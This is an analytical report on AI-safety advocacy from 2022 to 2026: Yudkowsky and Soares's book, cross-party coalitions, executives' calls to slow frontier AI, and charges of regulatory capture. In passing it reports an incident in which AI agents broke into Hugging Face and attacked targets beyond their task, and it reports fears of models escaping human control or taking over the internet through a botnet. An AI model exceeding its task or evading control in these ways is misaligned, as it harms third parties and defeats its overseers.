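Yudkowsky has made the blunt case for longer than anyone. TIME (2023) describes him as a founder of AI alignment who did not attend high school or college and wrote hundreds of articles on LessWrong about the dangers of AI. For most of that time he wrote for readers willing to follow a long argument online, and his institute worked on how to make AI safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned to the general public after giving up on his earlier approach. On April 1, 2022, he announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. He was serious, despite the date. The institute does not match its employees' retirement savings because it expects AI to make ordinary retirement planning pointless.

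In February 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky went on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. He told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but the interviewers were open to what he said, so he went on to give a TED talk and appear on many other podcasts, including one hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas.

That March he also wrote an article for TIME that called for a total halt to the development of powerful AI. He wanted international agreements that would let governments "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if someone broke the rules. The article brought a self-taught theorist's views to a White House press briefing. It also gave opponents a phrase they could quote without mentioning the agreements, but milder wording, such as "enforcement measures", would have drawn far less attention.

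### The book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out at a bad moment, on September 16, 2025. Many users had found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing the month before, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared, "The Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the leading companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that everyone will die if they succeed, partly because engineers do not fully understand how their models produce answers. Adler's review of their book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in tests, so the first real trial is the landing itself, and a small mistake can destroy the craft. Controlling a superintelligence would be even harder,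 because AI companies have nothing like the precise engineering that rocket scientists rely on.

The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, as the online magazine Persuasion noted when it interviewed Soares. The ranking is weaker evidence of public interest than it seems, because it partly measures how well existing supporters organised. Soares had asked LessWrong readers to order copies early, since early orders help a book onto the lists, and Aaronson passed on the request in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about a draft of the book. The ranking also doesn't show how many people bought or finished the book.

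Some reviewers engaged with the argument as Yudkowsky and Soares had hoped. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the scariest book of the year and held that the only question that mattered was whether its central claim was correct. Datta praised the clarity of the first part and introduced both men as AI scientists with serious credentials, which few people would have said of Yudkowsky twenty years earlier. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world, were hostile. They thought a book with such a title should be full of evidence and faulted it for falling short. Yet these opponents treated Yudkowsky as the AI safety community's spokesperson, calling him its "central figure" and the book the nearest thing it had to a canonical case.

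Other writers focused on Yudkowsky himself or on the book's title. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (Currier, 2025) quotes the opening of a New York Times profile, in which Yudkowsky tells the reporter at their first meeting that there is a 99.5% chance AI will kill him. The reporter goes on to call Yudkowsky "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". Williams (2026) writes in *Book review* that he had been reading widely about AI that year, but that this book was not on his list and he found its title hyperbolic.

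The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is blunt on purpose. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it thinks the public is sick of cautious, focus-grouped language and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly. More moderate people in the field think a careful tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. Each side sincerely believes its own message and also thinks it is the better publicity. The message people believe is not usually also the most persuasive one, which is a reason to be wary of both sides' views about what persuades.

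### Complaints from allies

Many of Yudkowsky's critics share his fear of AI. After his interviews in 2023, sympathetic viewers complained about his jargon, his facial expressions and a fedora that invited ridicule. Astral Codex Ten mocks this worry when it says moderates prefer "clean-shaven interlocutors" who don't spray spittle as they talk. The complaints come mostly from forum comments, and neither those nor forum users' polls of each other can show how a stranger reacts. The viewers who complain may know him too well to judge, or may be embarrassed to be associated with him.

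The more serious complaint is that Yudkowsky sounds too certain. He put the chance of doom at 100% in 2022, 99% in 2023 and 99.5% in the Times profile. Reporters who hear a number like that tend to write about the kind of person who would say it, and listeners who believe it have little reason to campaign. The book is somewhat better in this respect because its title is conditional. Everyone dies *if* someone builds superhuman AI, so people still have a reason to stop it.

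His defenders reply that he has improved, and that nobody else came forward. The book supports the first point, since working with a co-author and writing for a mass market produced a text that a newspaper reviewer could call clear. Soares has also taken over some of the interviews, including the one with Persuasion and another on The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*, whose audience the field has seldom reached. Dividing the work this way seems sensible, though nobody has measured whether audiences respond better to Soares.

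The second reply was nearly true in February 2023 but became less so within months, as Hinton and Bengio began to speak out. Even then, Hinton did not support a pause, let alone the complete halt Yudkowsky wanted. Until about 2025, very few people with any public standing were willing to say that nobody should build superintelligence at all.

It is also hard to show that Yudkowsky's tone has divided people by party. Crenshaw and The American Conservative are on the right, and some of the book's admirers are on the left. When Donald Trump dismissed talk of catastrophe as a "HOAX" in September 2026, he was responding to calls for a slowdown from company heads, who speak much more mildly than Yudkowsky.

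Blunt warnings may carry a risk of violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This doesn't show that the book prompted the attack, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in quieter critics. But if millions of people hear that a few named companies are about to kill their families, one or two may turn to violence rather than wait for a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that staying silent about a danger to everyone would be worse, but that is convincing only if they are roughly right about the danger. Research into other movements gives some guidance on whether such warnings help or hurt more moderate campaigners.

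### Casar and the crowded conference room

The best recent evidence that the book changed a politician's mind concerns Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to the blogger Zvi, the book directly convinced Casar that AI is an existential risk, which prepared him to react to the Hugging Face break-in and to Jacob Coxon's resignation. Zvi's account is second-hand and one sentence long.

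Casar's public statements are consistent with this but do not confirm it. Early in 2026 he was worried about surveillance and weapons, and in the Congressional Progressive Caucus's *‘Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act’* he attacked the Defense Department for pressing Anthropic to drop limits on both. On August 10, a few weeks after the break-in, he led 18 members of Congress in demanding open hearings with the heads of AI companies, citing both safety and job losses. His office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) gives the text.

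Rep. Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders announced their bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have inspired it, but the break-ins could have. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to "a frightening new story" about the technology companies nearly every day. Casar said on television that he was concerned about the constant news of models escaping human control, according to Grabien's transcript, *Dem Rep. Casar*. ControlAI had also advised on the bill, so he had several possible influences besides the book.

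Casar's language that month was as plain as Soares could want. In WYSO's radio interview *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he described superintelligence as "like an AI superweapon" and said that whoever won the race with China would fall off a cliff at the finish line. A day later he urged lawmakers and the public to face the dangers more candidly, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

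Yudkowsky and Soares's blunt book may have persuaded Casar, but he relied on the authority of company heads to persuade others. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports him arguing that if Altman and Dario Amodei sign statements likening AI to nuclear weapons, the country needs a federal agency for AI like the one it had for those weapons. He was probably thinking of the 2023 extinction statement, which Yudkowsky and Soares considered too mild.

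Zvi quotes a story from September that Soares told Matt Stieb of Intelligencer, New York magazine's news site. Soares said he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention, but when he went to Washington to meet one representative, others kept stopping in. They found a conference room and left the door open, and about six members came through "frantically asking a bunch of questions", such as how much time was left and what to do. It seemed to Soares that they were asking for the first time.

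This is in some tension with his essay from the previous year, in which the elected official at dinner already feared that superintelligence would arrive within three years. Perhaps that official was unusual, or perhaps many lawmakers had worried in private and only now felt able, or obliged, to ask what they should do.

Soares had hoped that politicians, journalists and ordinary people might be taking extinction seriously by the end of 2025. Instead, in March 2026, he was a guest on the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). In April a House subcommittee's discussion of AI did turn to fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. But wider interest came only after Coxon's posts, when The Korea Times found that lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI were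 joining this one. An adviser told Hindustan Times that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. If that was even roughly true, the book had not reached most of Congress after a year on sale.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that Soares and Yudkowsky made the same claims a year before Coxon, and suggests that people believed Coxon partly because they assume those who make a technology know it best. Yudkowsky has never worked for a frontier lab, so speaking more plainly would not give him that advantage. This is one reason others have called on the labs' own researchers to take a public stance.

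Events were probably the main reason for the crowd in the conference room. The book had been out for ten months before the Hugging Face break-in, and Soares says he had been struggling to get meetings. But the book helps explain why the lawmakers came to him. They wanted to know how long they had and what to do, and he had spent the year answering those questions in public while many of his colleagues were talking about bioweapons and annual reports.

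## The case for many messengers from outside the field

In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer. By September Sanders was warning a crowd in Washington that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape human control. Few of his followers read LessWrong, and many would distrust anyone from Silicon Valley, but they have listened to him for years. Some people in and around the field therefore think it should stop looking for one spokesperson. Every audience already trusts somebody, and the field could try to convince those people and let them make the case.

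### Who came to the protest

Transformer argued for messengers from outside the field in April 2026, in an essay on why the movement needs "normies", slang for people outside a subculture. A month earlier, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people had protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. They were very earnest, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke for people who remember how OpenAI's board explained its firing of Sam Altman in 2023. The protesters also called on company heads to promise to pause if everyone else did, a reasonable demand but one that is hard to put into a chant.

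Many of the people most worried about AI were outside the AI safety field. A 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation, which tests messages about AI on the public, found that women were more than twice as concerned as men, according to Transformer. Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, said organisers should put the people a problem hurts most at the centre because they will fight hardest. For AI, these might be women humiliated by deepfakes, or content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for video makers, doubted that a field in which "brown people don't have a voice" could find a solution that benefited him.

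McCoy would start with what already troubles such people. He calls worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms" of a deeper problem, which he sees as a small set of billionaires with enormous power and nobody to restrain them. In his view, extinction is the worst thing they might cause. John Sherman, the former spokesman for the Center for AI Safety, suggests taking "side roads", so that a conversation about a data centre behind the local school can later turn to the risk of extinction. He wants ordinary people to have these conversations in their own communities.

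McCoy's diagnosis covers only part of what people fear from AI. A company that can ignore its workers and neighbours can probably ignore a safety inspector too. But a government laboratory with no billionaires involved could also lose control of a superintelligence. Someone who joined the cause to restrain the rich might be glad to see that laboratory built.

Ordinary speech also has its risks. Transformer reports that Sherman lost his job at the Center little more than two weeks after it hired him, because clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the race. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. A campaign with hundreds of surrogates should expect more clips like these.

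### A model from climate campaigning

Anyone who wants to recruit local messengers first needs to know whom each audience listens to. In 2026 a communications specialist with more than ten years in climate work proposed that AI safety copy Climate Outreach, a British charity that has studied this question for climate change. Climate Outreach surveyed 10,385 people and sorted the British public into seven groups by their underlying values instead of their age or income. It then identified what motivates each group and whom it trusts. The charity shares the results for free and trains people to use them. Because it stays out of party politics, local councils and the UN's climate panel have adopted its work.

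The AI version would ask the same seven groups about AI, test different wordings on them and identify the messengers each group trusts. It could take general data on attitudes from an existing survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The proposer found most parts of this work being done somewhere among the field's several hundred organisations, but none seemed to be training doctors, clergy and other trusted non-experts to reach sceptical adults who aren't looking for information about AI.

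The proposer expected modest benefits. Research on other movements suggests that opinion might shift by a few percentage points to a little over ten, with weaker effects on policy. One commenter doubted that the general public was the right audience and suggested starting with policy staff and professional groups.

A larger difficulty is that the research might lead messengers to avoid mentioning extinction. The proposal cites a test from November 2025 in which messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. The proposer expected a similar result in most of the seven groups. Climate campaigners can avoid this problem by talking about clean air, because closing a coal plant both cleans the air and cuts carbon dioxide. But a law that protects jobs from AI doesn't necessarily make superintelligence any safer.

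### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute recruited well-known messengers. On October 22, 2025, it published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably.

The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more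 than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. TPUSA, the website of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, reported the statement to readers whom AI researchers seldom reach. Its article named the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson first, followed by the AI researchers Bengio and Hinton.

The signatories did not all read the statement the same way. Stuart Russell saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary as well as dangerous, which sounds like a reason never to build them. Soares would have written a different statement, according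 to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, but signed because he did not want to quarrel over small differences. All of them could sign partly because the text doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agree, or how large a majority counts as buy-in, and a government that adopted it would have to answer both questions.

The institute also polled 2,000 US adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It found that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, another 34% wanted developers to wait until they could show that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Strong regulation had 73% support. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But his 95% includes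 the roughly three in ten who did not choose a ban, a delay or fast development.

Respondents rated extinction among the top reasons against advanced AI. In the Seismic Foundation's poll, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI, but the questions were different. The institute's pollsters described superhuman AI and then asked whether extinction was a good reason not to build it. People can find a reason convincing when someone raises it and still worry more about other things.

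### From New Orleans to the Pro-Human Assembly

Signing a one-sentence statement takes little effort, so the institute next tried to get different kinds of people to agree on a programme. In January 2026, about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans, including union representatives, church leaders, progressive organisers and pro-Trump commentators. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room.

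The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. It had invited people from the industry in 2017, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed an earlier set of its principles. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of the institute's programmes, said she had noticed that companies come to dominate such meetings through their size and money.

The group's work became *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which has 33 principles. At least 94% of those at the meeting approved each principle, though the organisers had chosen who was there. Seven principles concern keeping humans in charge, and one of these repeats the October call to prohibit superintelligence, with the same two conditions. The rest cover subjects such as monopolies, labels for AI-generated content and chatbots that make children emotionally attached to them. By the institute's count, 313 organisations have since supported the declaration.

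Javorsky accepted that a room full of activists can mistake their own views for the public's. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, and 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone had proved it safe. Some of the choices were rather easy, such as the one in which 80% preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI.

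On September 15, a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the institute brought the coalition to Washington for a day of speeches called the Pro-Human Assembly. Nearly 300 people heard Sanders speak, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), while the institute counts more than 650 participants. Coxon was on the programme, along with union presidents, members of Congress from both parties, an archbishop and the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Bannon took the stage directly after Sanders, but Sanders's spokesperson said the two did not wish to appear together and were not coordinating, according to Il Foglio's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon join forces against the "tech oligarchs"* (2026).

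### What the allies ask for

Sanders is the ally whose demands are closest to PauseAI's. In his speech, quoted by Common Dreams, he said the pause should last until a new federal regulator was running and had a process for reviewing models. He defended the idea of a treaty with China by noting that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had managed to agree on nuclear arms. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

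Bannon told the same audience, "We're not doomers". He expected Congress to take too long and wanted the president to act alone. He also wanted the government to remove all Chinese nationals from American labs. Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio want an international body to set standards, which would require Chinese and American researchers to talk to each other. Bannon's proposal would make that harder. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, thought the event showed the limits of the new alliance.

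Other Republicans have come to the subject through concerns about work and family. The National reported that Chip Roy, a congressman from Texas, told the Assembly he feared a surge in unemployment and believed God had given people dominion over the planet. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. These measures are useful for a family whose child has become attached to a chatbot, but they don't limit what frontier labs can build.

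Religious leaders can reach far larger audiences than any AI researcher. Shortly after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. He chose his name partly because of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. His first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, concerns AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *Communications* page has a guide to it. But Benanti's signature on the October statement did not commit the Pope to a prohibition, and someone can defend the dignity of labour without having a view on whether machines could kill everyone.

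Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, did sign the statement. He asked for "clear and morally informed parameters" and wanted AI to relieve suffering. Moore's moral objection goes further than most of the field's. Many on the AI safety side would want a superintelligence built if engineers learned to control it reliably, because it might cure diseases and end poverty. Moore calls for tools that cure diseases but not for autonomous machines smarter than people, which suggests he would object even then.

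The trade unions mostly want power over how employers use AI. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wants politicians to treat safety as at least as important as innovation. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that she offered her union's agreement with Microsoft as a model. The agreement protects students' data from being used to train AI. It covers a product already in schools and does not apply to Microsoft's research.

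The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported the "spirit" of the declaration but added its own statement, in which it asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. It also stressed the technology's limitations and insisted that AI does not replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs need. AI safety advocates fear almost the reverse, that AI will soon do nearly all intellectual work better than people. The two groups can support the same bill for now, but each new demonstration of what AI can do would weaken the institute's argument and strengthen the safety advocates' case.

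Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wants Congress to protect children from social media as well as AI. She told Curi that parents would not trade a good children's online safety law for a bad AI law. An AI safety lobbyist might be tempted by such a compromise if it contained strict rules for frontier models.

### Objections and the coalition's answers

The mixture of names was always likely to amuse people. In *Steves Unite*, a report on the October statement, Dupré described its supporters as a "staggeringly idiosyncratic array" of religious, media and technology figures. The headlines about the Assembly were mostly about Sanders and Bannon appearing at the same event. Those headlines probably reached many people who would have ignored another panel of computer scientists, but readers of such a headline mainly learn that two enemies agree and have to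 read on to find out what the two men fear.

Tegmark thinks the coalition's odd breadth is a strength. He told the AFP news agency that it was striking at a time of deep polarisation, in a report TAG24 carried as *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Celebrities also don't seem to be the main cause of the mockery, since a week before the October statement the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" over a warning from one of its executives.

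Leicht's worry that allies will replace the message with their own is harder to answer. In the week of the Assembly, the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to shield households from higher electricity costs caused by data centres. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI and said companies should police safety themselves. Much as Leicht had predicted, voters were angry about AI and Congress was about to offer them a measure unrelated to superintelligence.

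McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the laws contain. If existential risk is already last on the public's list, the AI safety side has little to lose by joining people with more popular complaints. The declaration gives this some support, since teachers, actors and evangelicals endorsed a text that includes the prohibition on superintelligence. But they also endorsed 32 other principles, and a union leader who gets one meeting with a senator will presumably use it for the ones her members care about.

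Sanders shows that an ally can keep the original message. He talks constantly about jobs and billionaires, yet his bill would ban superintelligence. He had met Soares and Yudkowsky, and ControlAI had advised on the bill, so the field had put some effort into explaining its case to him. Allies who have only signed a declaration may not have heard the argument in detail.

A signature commits a famous person to very little. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley did not heed the institute's 2023 letter, despite its publicity. Still, at least five of the October signatories (Bannon, Kim, Gordon-Levitt, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the Democratic congressman Don Beyer) were on the Assembly's programme eleven months later. That is a respectable number for a list of celebrities, although speaking to a sympathetic audience takes less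 commitment than campaigning.

Weingarten told Nguyen that principles are only the start of a coalition. Her union can put some pressure on lawmakers over child safety by itself, but she thinks they will become nervous when other unions, churches and a few of their own political allies make the same demand. That pressure depends on members voting accordingly, and the early evidence is discouraging. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who spoke at the Assembly, had lost a congressional primary in June that centred on AI safety. The institute could not have campaigned for him because American law bars charities like it from endorsing candidates. Unions face looser rules and have members to mobilise, so their support could matter more than a prince's if they chose to use it on superintelligence.

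## Company heads as safety voices, and the charge that the warnings serve interests

On September 12, 2026, three days before Sanders and Bannon addressed the Pro-Human Assembly, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked his own industry to slow down. Within days Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead three of Anthropic's main rivals, publicly agreed with him. No union or church could have got that response from them. But all four men lead companies that sell the technology they were warning about, and critics immediately asked what they stood to gain.

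### The executives' case

Company heads had been talking about catastrophe for years, and all four of these men had signed either the pause letter or the extinction statement in 2023. Their jobs also bring them press coverage that few professors can get. When Amodei finished a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, he showed it to reporters before publishing it, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world. Quartz wrote that the essay also read as a positioning statement for his company.

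The best reason to listen to the executives is that they see the systems first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, also alarmed him. Nobody was hurt, but he feared that within 6–12 months an equally disobedient and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

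Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

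His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

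Company heads can also act on what they say. A professor can only recommend that Anthropic let auditors in, while Amodei committed the company to it in the same essay. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and a day later he added that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable model for about two weeks. Musk replied only "Dario is right" and made no commitment for his company.

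Altman and Amodei took their case to the UN Security Council on September 23. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. He also warned that anyone who claimed to be AI's only trustworthy steward could use that belief to justify almost anything, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). Altman named nobody, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had accused Amodei of believing this about himself, and Amodei had called the accusation an outrageous lie.

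Britain and France supported international rules at the meeting. The United States opposed a global regulator, so the two executives were asking for more oversight than their own government wanted.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

David Sacks is the best-known person to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Donald Trump's AI adviser until May 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, traces his suspicion to a podcast in May 2025. He said then that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but that Amodei was hyping it far beyond the evidence and must have an agenda. By October he was calling that agenda a "sophisticated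 regulatory capture strategy".

Sacks made his best argument the day after Amodei's essay came out. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. He told Amodei and Altman to slow down, since their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He argued that this was also good business, because they would face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers wanted reliable models anyway. If they agreed to slow down only in return for their preferred regulations, he said, people would know that the regulations had been the aim all along. He told CBS News much the same in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*: "If you can't control it, then don't do it."

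The charge has some historical support. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, pointed out that AT&T sought regulation in 1913 and got a government-enforced telephone monopoly for 70 years. Mark MacCarthy, who has studied antitrust policy for decades, told The National that the comparison is not quite accurate. He blames the recent incidents on negligent design and testing. He favours compulsory safety testing but thinks vague agreements to slow down might do more harm than good.

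The charge also comes from people who want much stricter regulation than Sacks does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he says but argues that all of the proposals benefit Anthropic, which Karpf thinks is leading the race, because they would impose on its rivals the kind of testing it already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic sold them that autumn, at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion according to Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*.

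Karpf is most persuasive on the evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside a bank because the law puts them there and the government can fine the bank. An evaluator who sits in Anthropic's office, with the same skills as the people at the next desk but a fifth of their pay, will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accountants who failed to expose the fraud at Enron. Amodei isn't relying on goodwill alone, since he asks governments to make other companies follow his example. But he suggests evaluators such as METR, a private research group whose independence from Anthropic both Sacks and Karpf doubt.

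The timing fits both readings of Amodei's motives. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, and he wants a slower pace now that Anthropic leads. He says his view shifted because the models changed, though a cynic would put it down to Anthropic's lead.

Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the other company heads. If a slower pace mostly protects the leader, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had good reason to oppose it. But they could all still gain at the expense of smaller companies, which is what Aidan Gomez of the Canadian start-up Cohere meant when he called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Evaluators and compliance staff cost a small company a larger share of its budget. Gomez has an interest too, as does Sacks, who has invested in SpaceX and many other companies.

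Sacks's advice to just slow down overlooks that if Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI takes the lead. He told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, and in the same post he ridiculed their request for an exemption. He is right, though, that they could do a lot without an exemption, as Altman conceded that weekend.

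A better test of regulatory capture would be whether the companies accept both official testing and full liability for the harm their models cause. A company that wants protection would prefer an approval process that shields it from lawsuits. Sacks accuses Amodei and Altman of wanting such a process, while MacCarthy wants both testing and liability.

The warnings could serve the companies' interests and still be true. Huang suggested that the labs talk up security problems because they plan to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. But OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to have people with no financial stake in companies such as Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that rules are unnecessary.

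### The donor network

Some of the same critics say that rich donors linked to effective altruism manufactured the alarm. They focus on Jacob Coxon's resignation. *Follow the Power*, published by Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that supports Sacks, reports that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread. Three professional advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The newsletter says that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025, and that in 2021 Tallinn led the first big investment round in Anthropic, the company Coxon was leaving.

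Coxon clearly planned the publicity. Wilcox says that a communications firm, DEY, was also seeking interviews for him. But people who expect to make news often talk to a newspaper first, as Amodei did in January. By the newsletter's own timeline, the Journal's story was already out, so anyone who worked on AI policy could have gone looking for the thread, which could explain the quick responses. The newsletter admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

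The charge is stronger when it concerns who gets paid. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, another article from the same newsletter, Amuse on X, calls a funder's ability to choose whom to pay "selection power". A patron who commissions only painters who share his taste can fill the galleries with it without ever telling them what to paint. Nobody has to give an order, so the usual assurances of editorial independence don't answer the complaint.

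The main example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work in newsrooms and gives grants for coverage of AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million in donations to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million (89%), Tallinn $2.1 million, and the Future of Life Institute $150,000. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic.

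Tarbell's influence is growing. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) describes it as close to the AI safety movement and reports that it plans to spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants are $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR, and another $250,000 for NPR itself, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. Transformer, a Tarbell project that has covered the AI safety movement closely, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. It discloses this in *Editorial standards and ethics* and says its funders have no say over its journalism.

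Tarbell makes the same promise about its fellows. Its director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that they and their newsrooms have complete autonomy (*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*). Tarbell says it chooses applicants for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. NBC has disclosed on air or in print where a fellow's salary came from, which at least lets the audience judge.

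The newsletter's author applied for a Tarbell grant himself to test whether the centre selects people for their views. He announced in advance that a rejection would prove it was buying a viewpoint. That would not follow, because most grant programmes reject many applicants for a variety of reasons. A fair test would compare the success rates of equally experienced applicants with different views, or compare what Tarbell's fellows write with what their colleagues write about the same events. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

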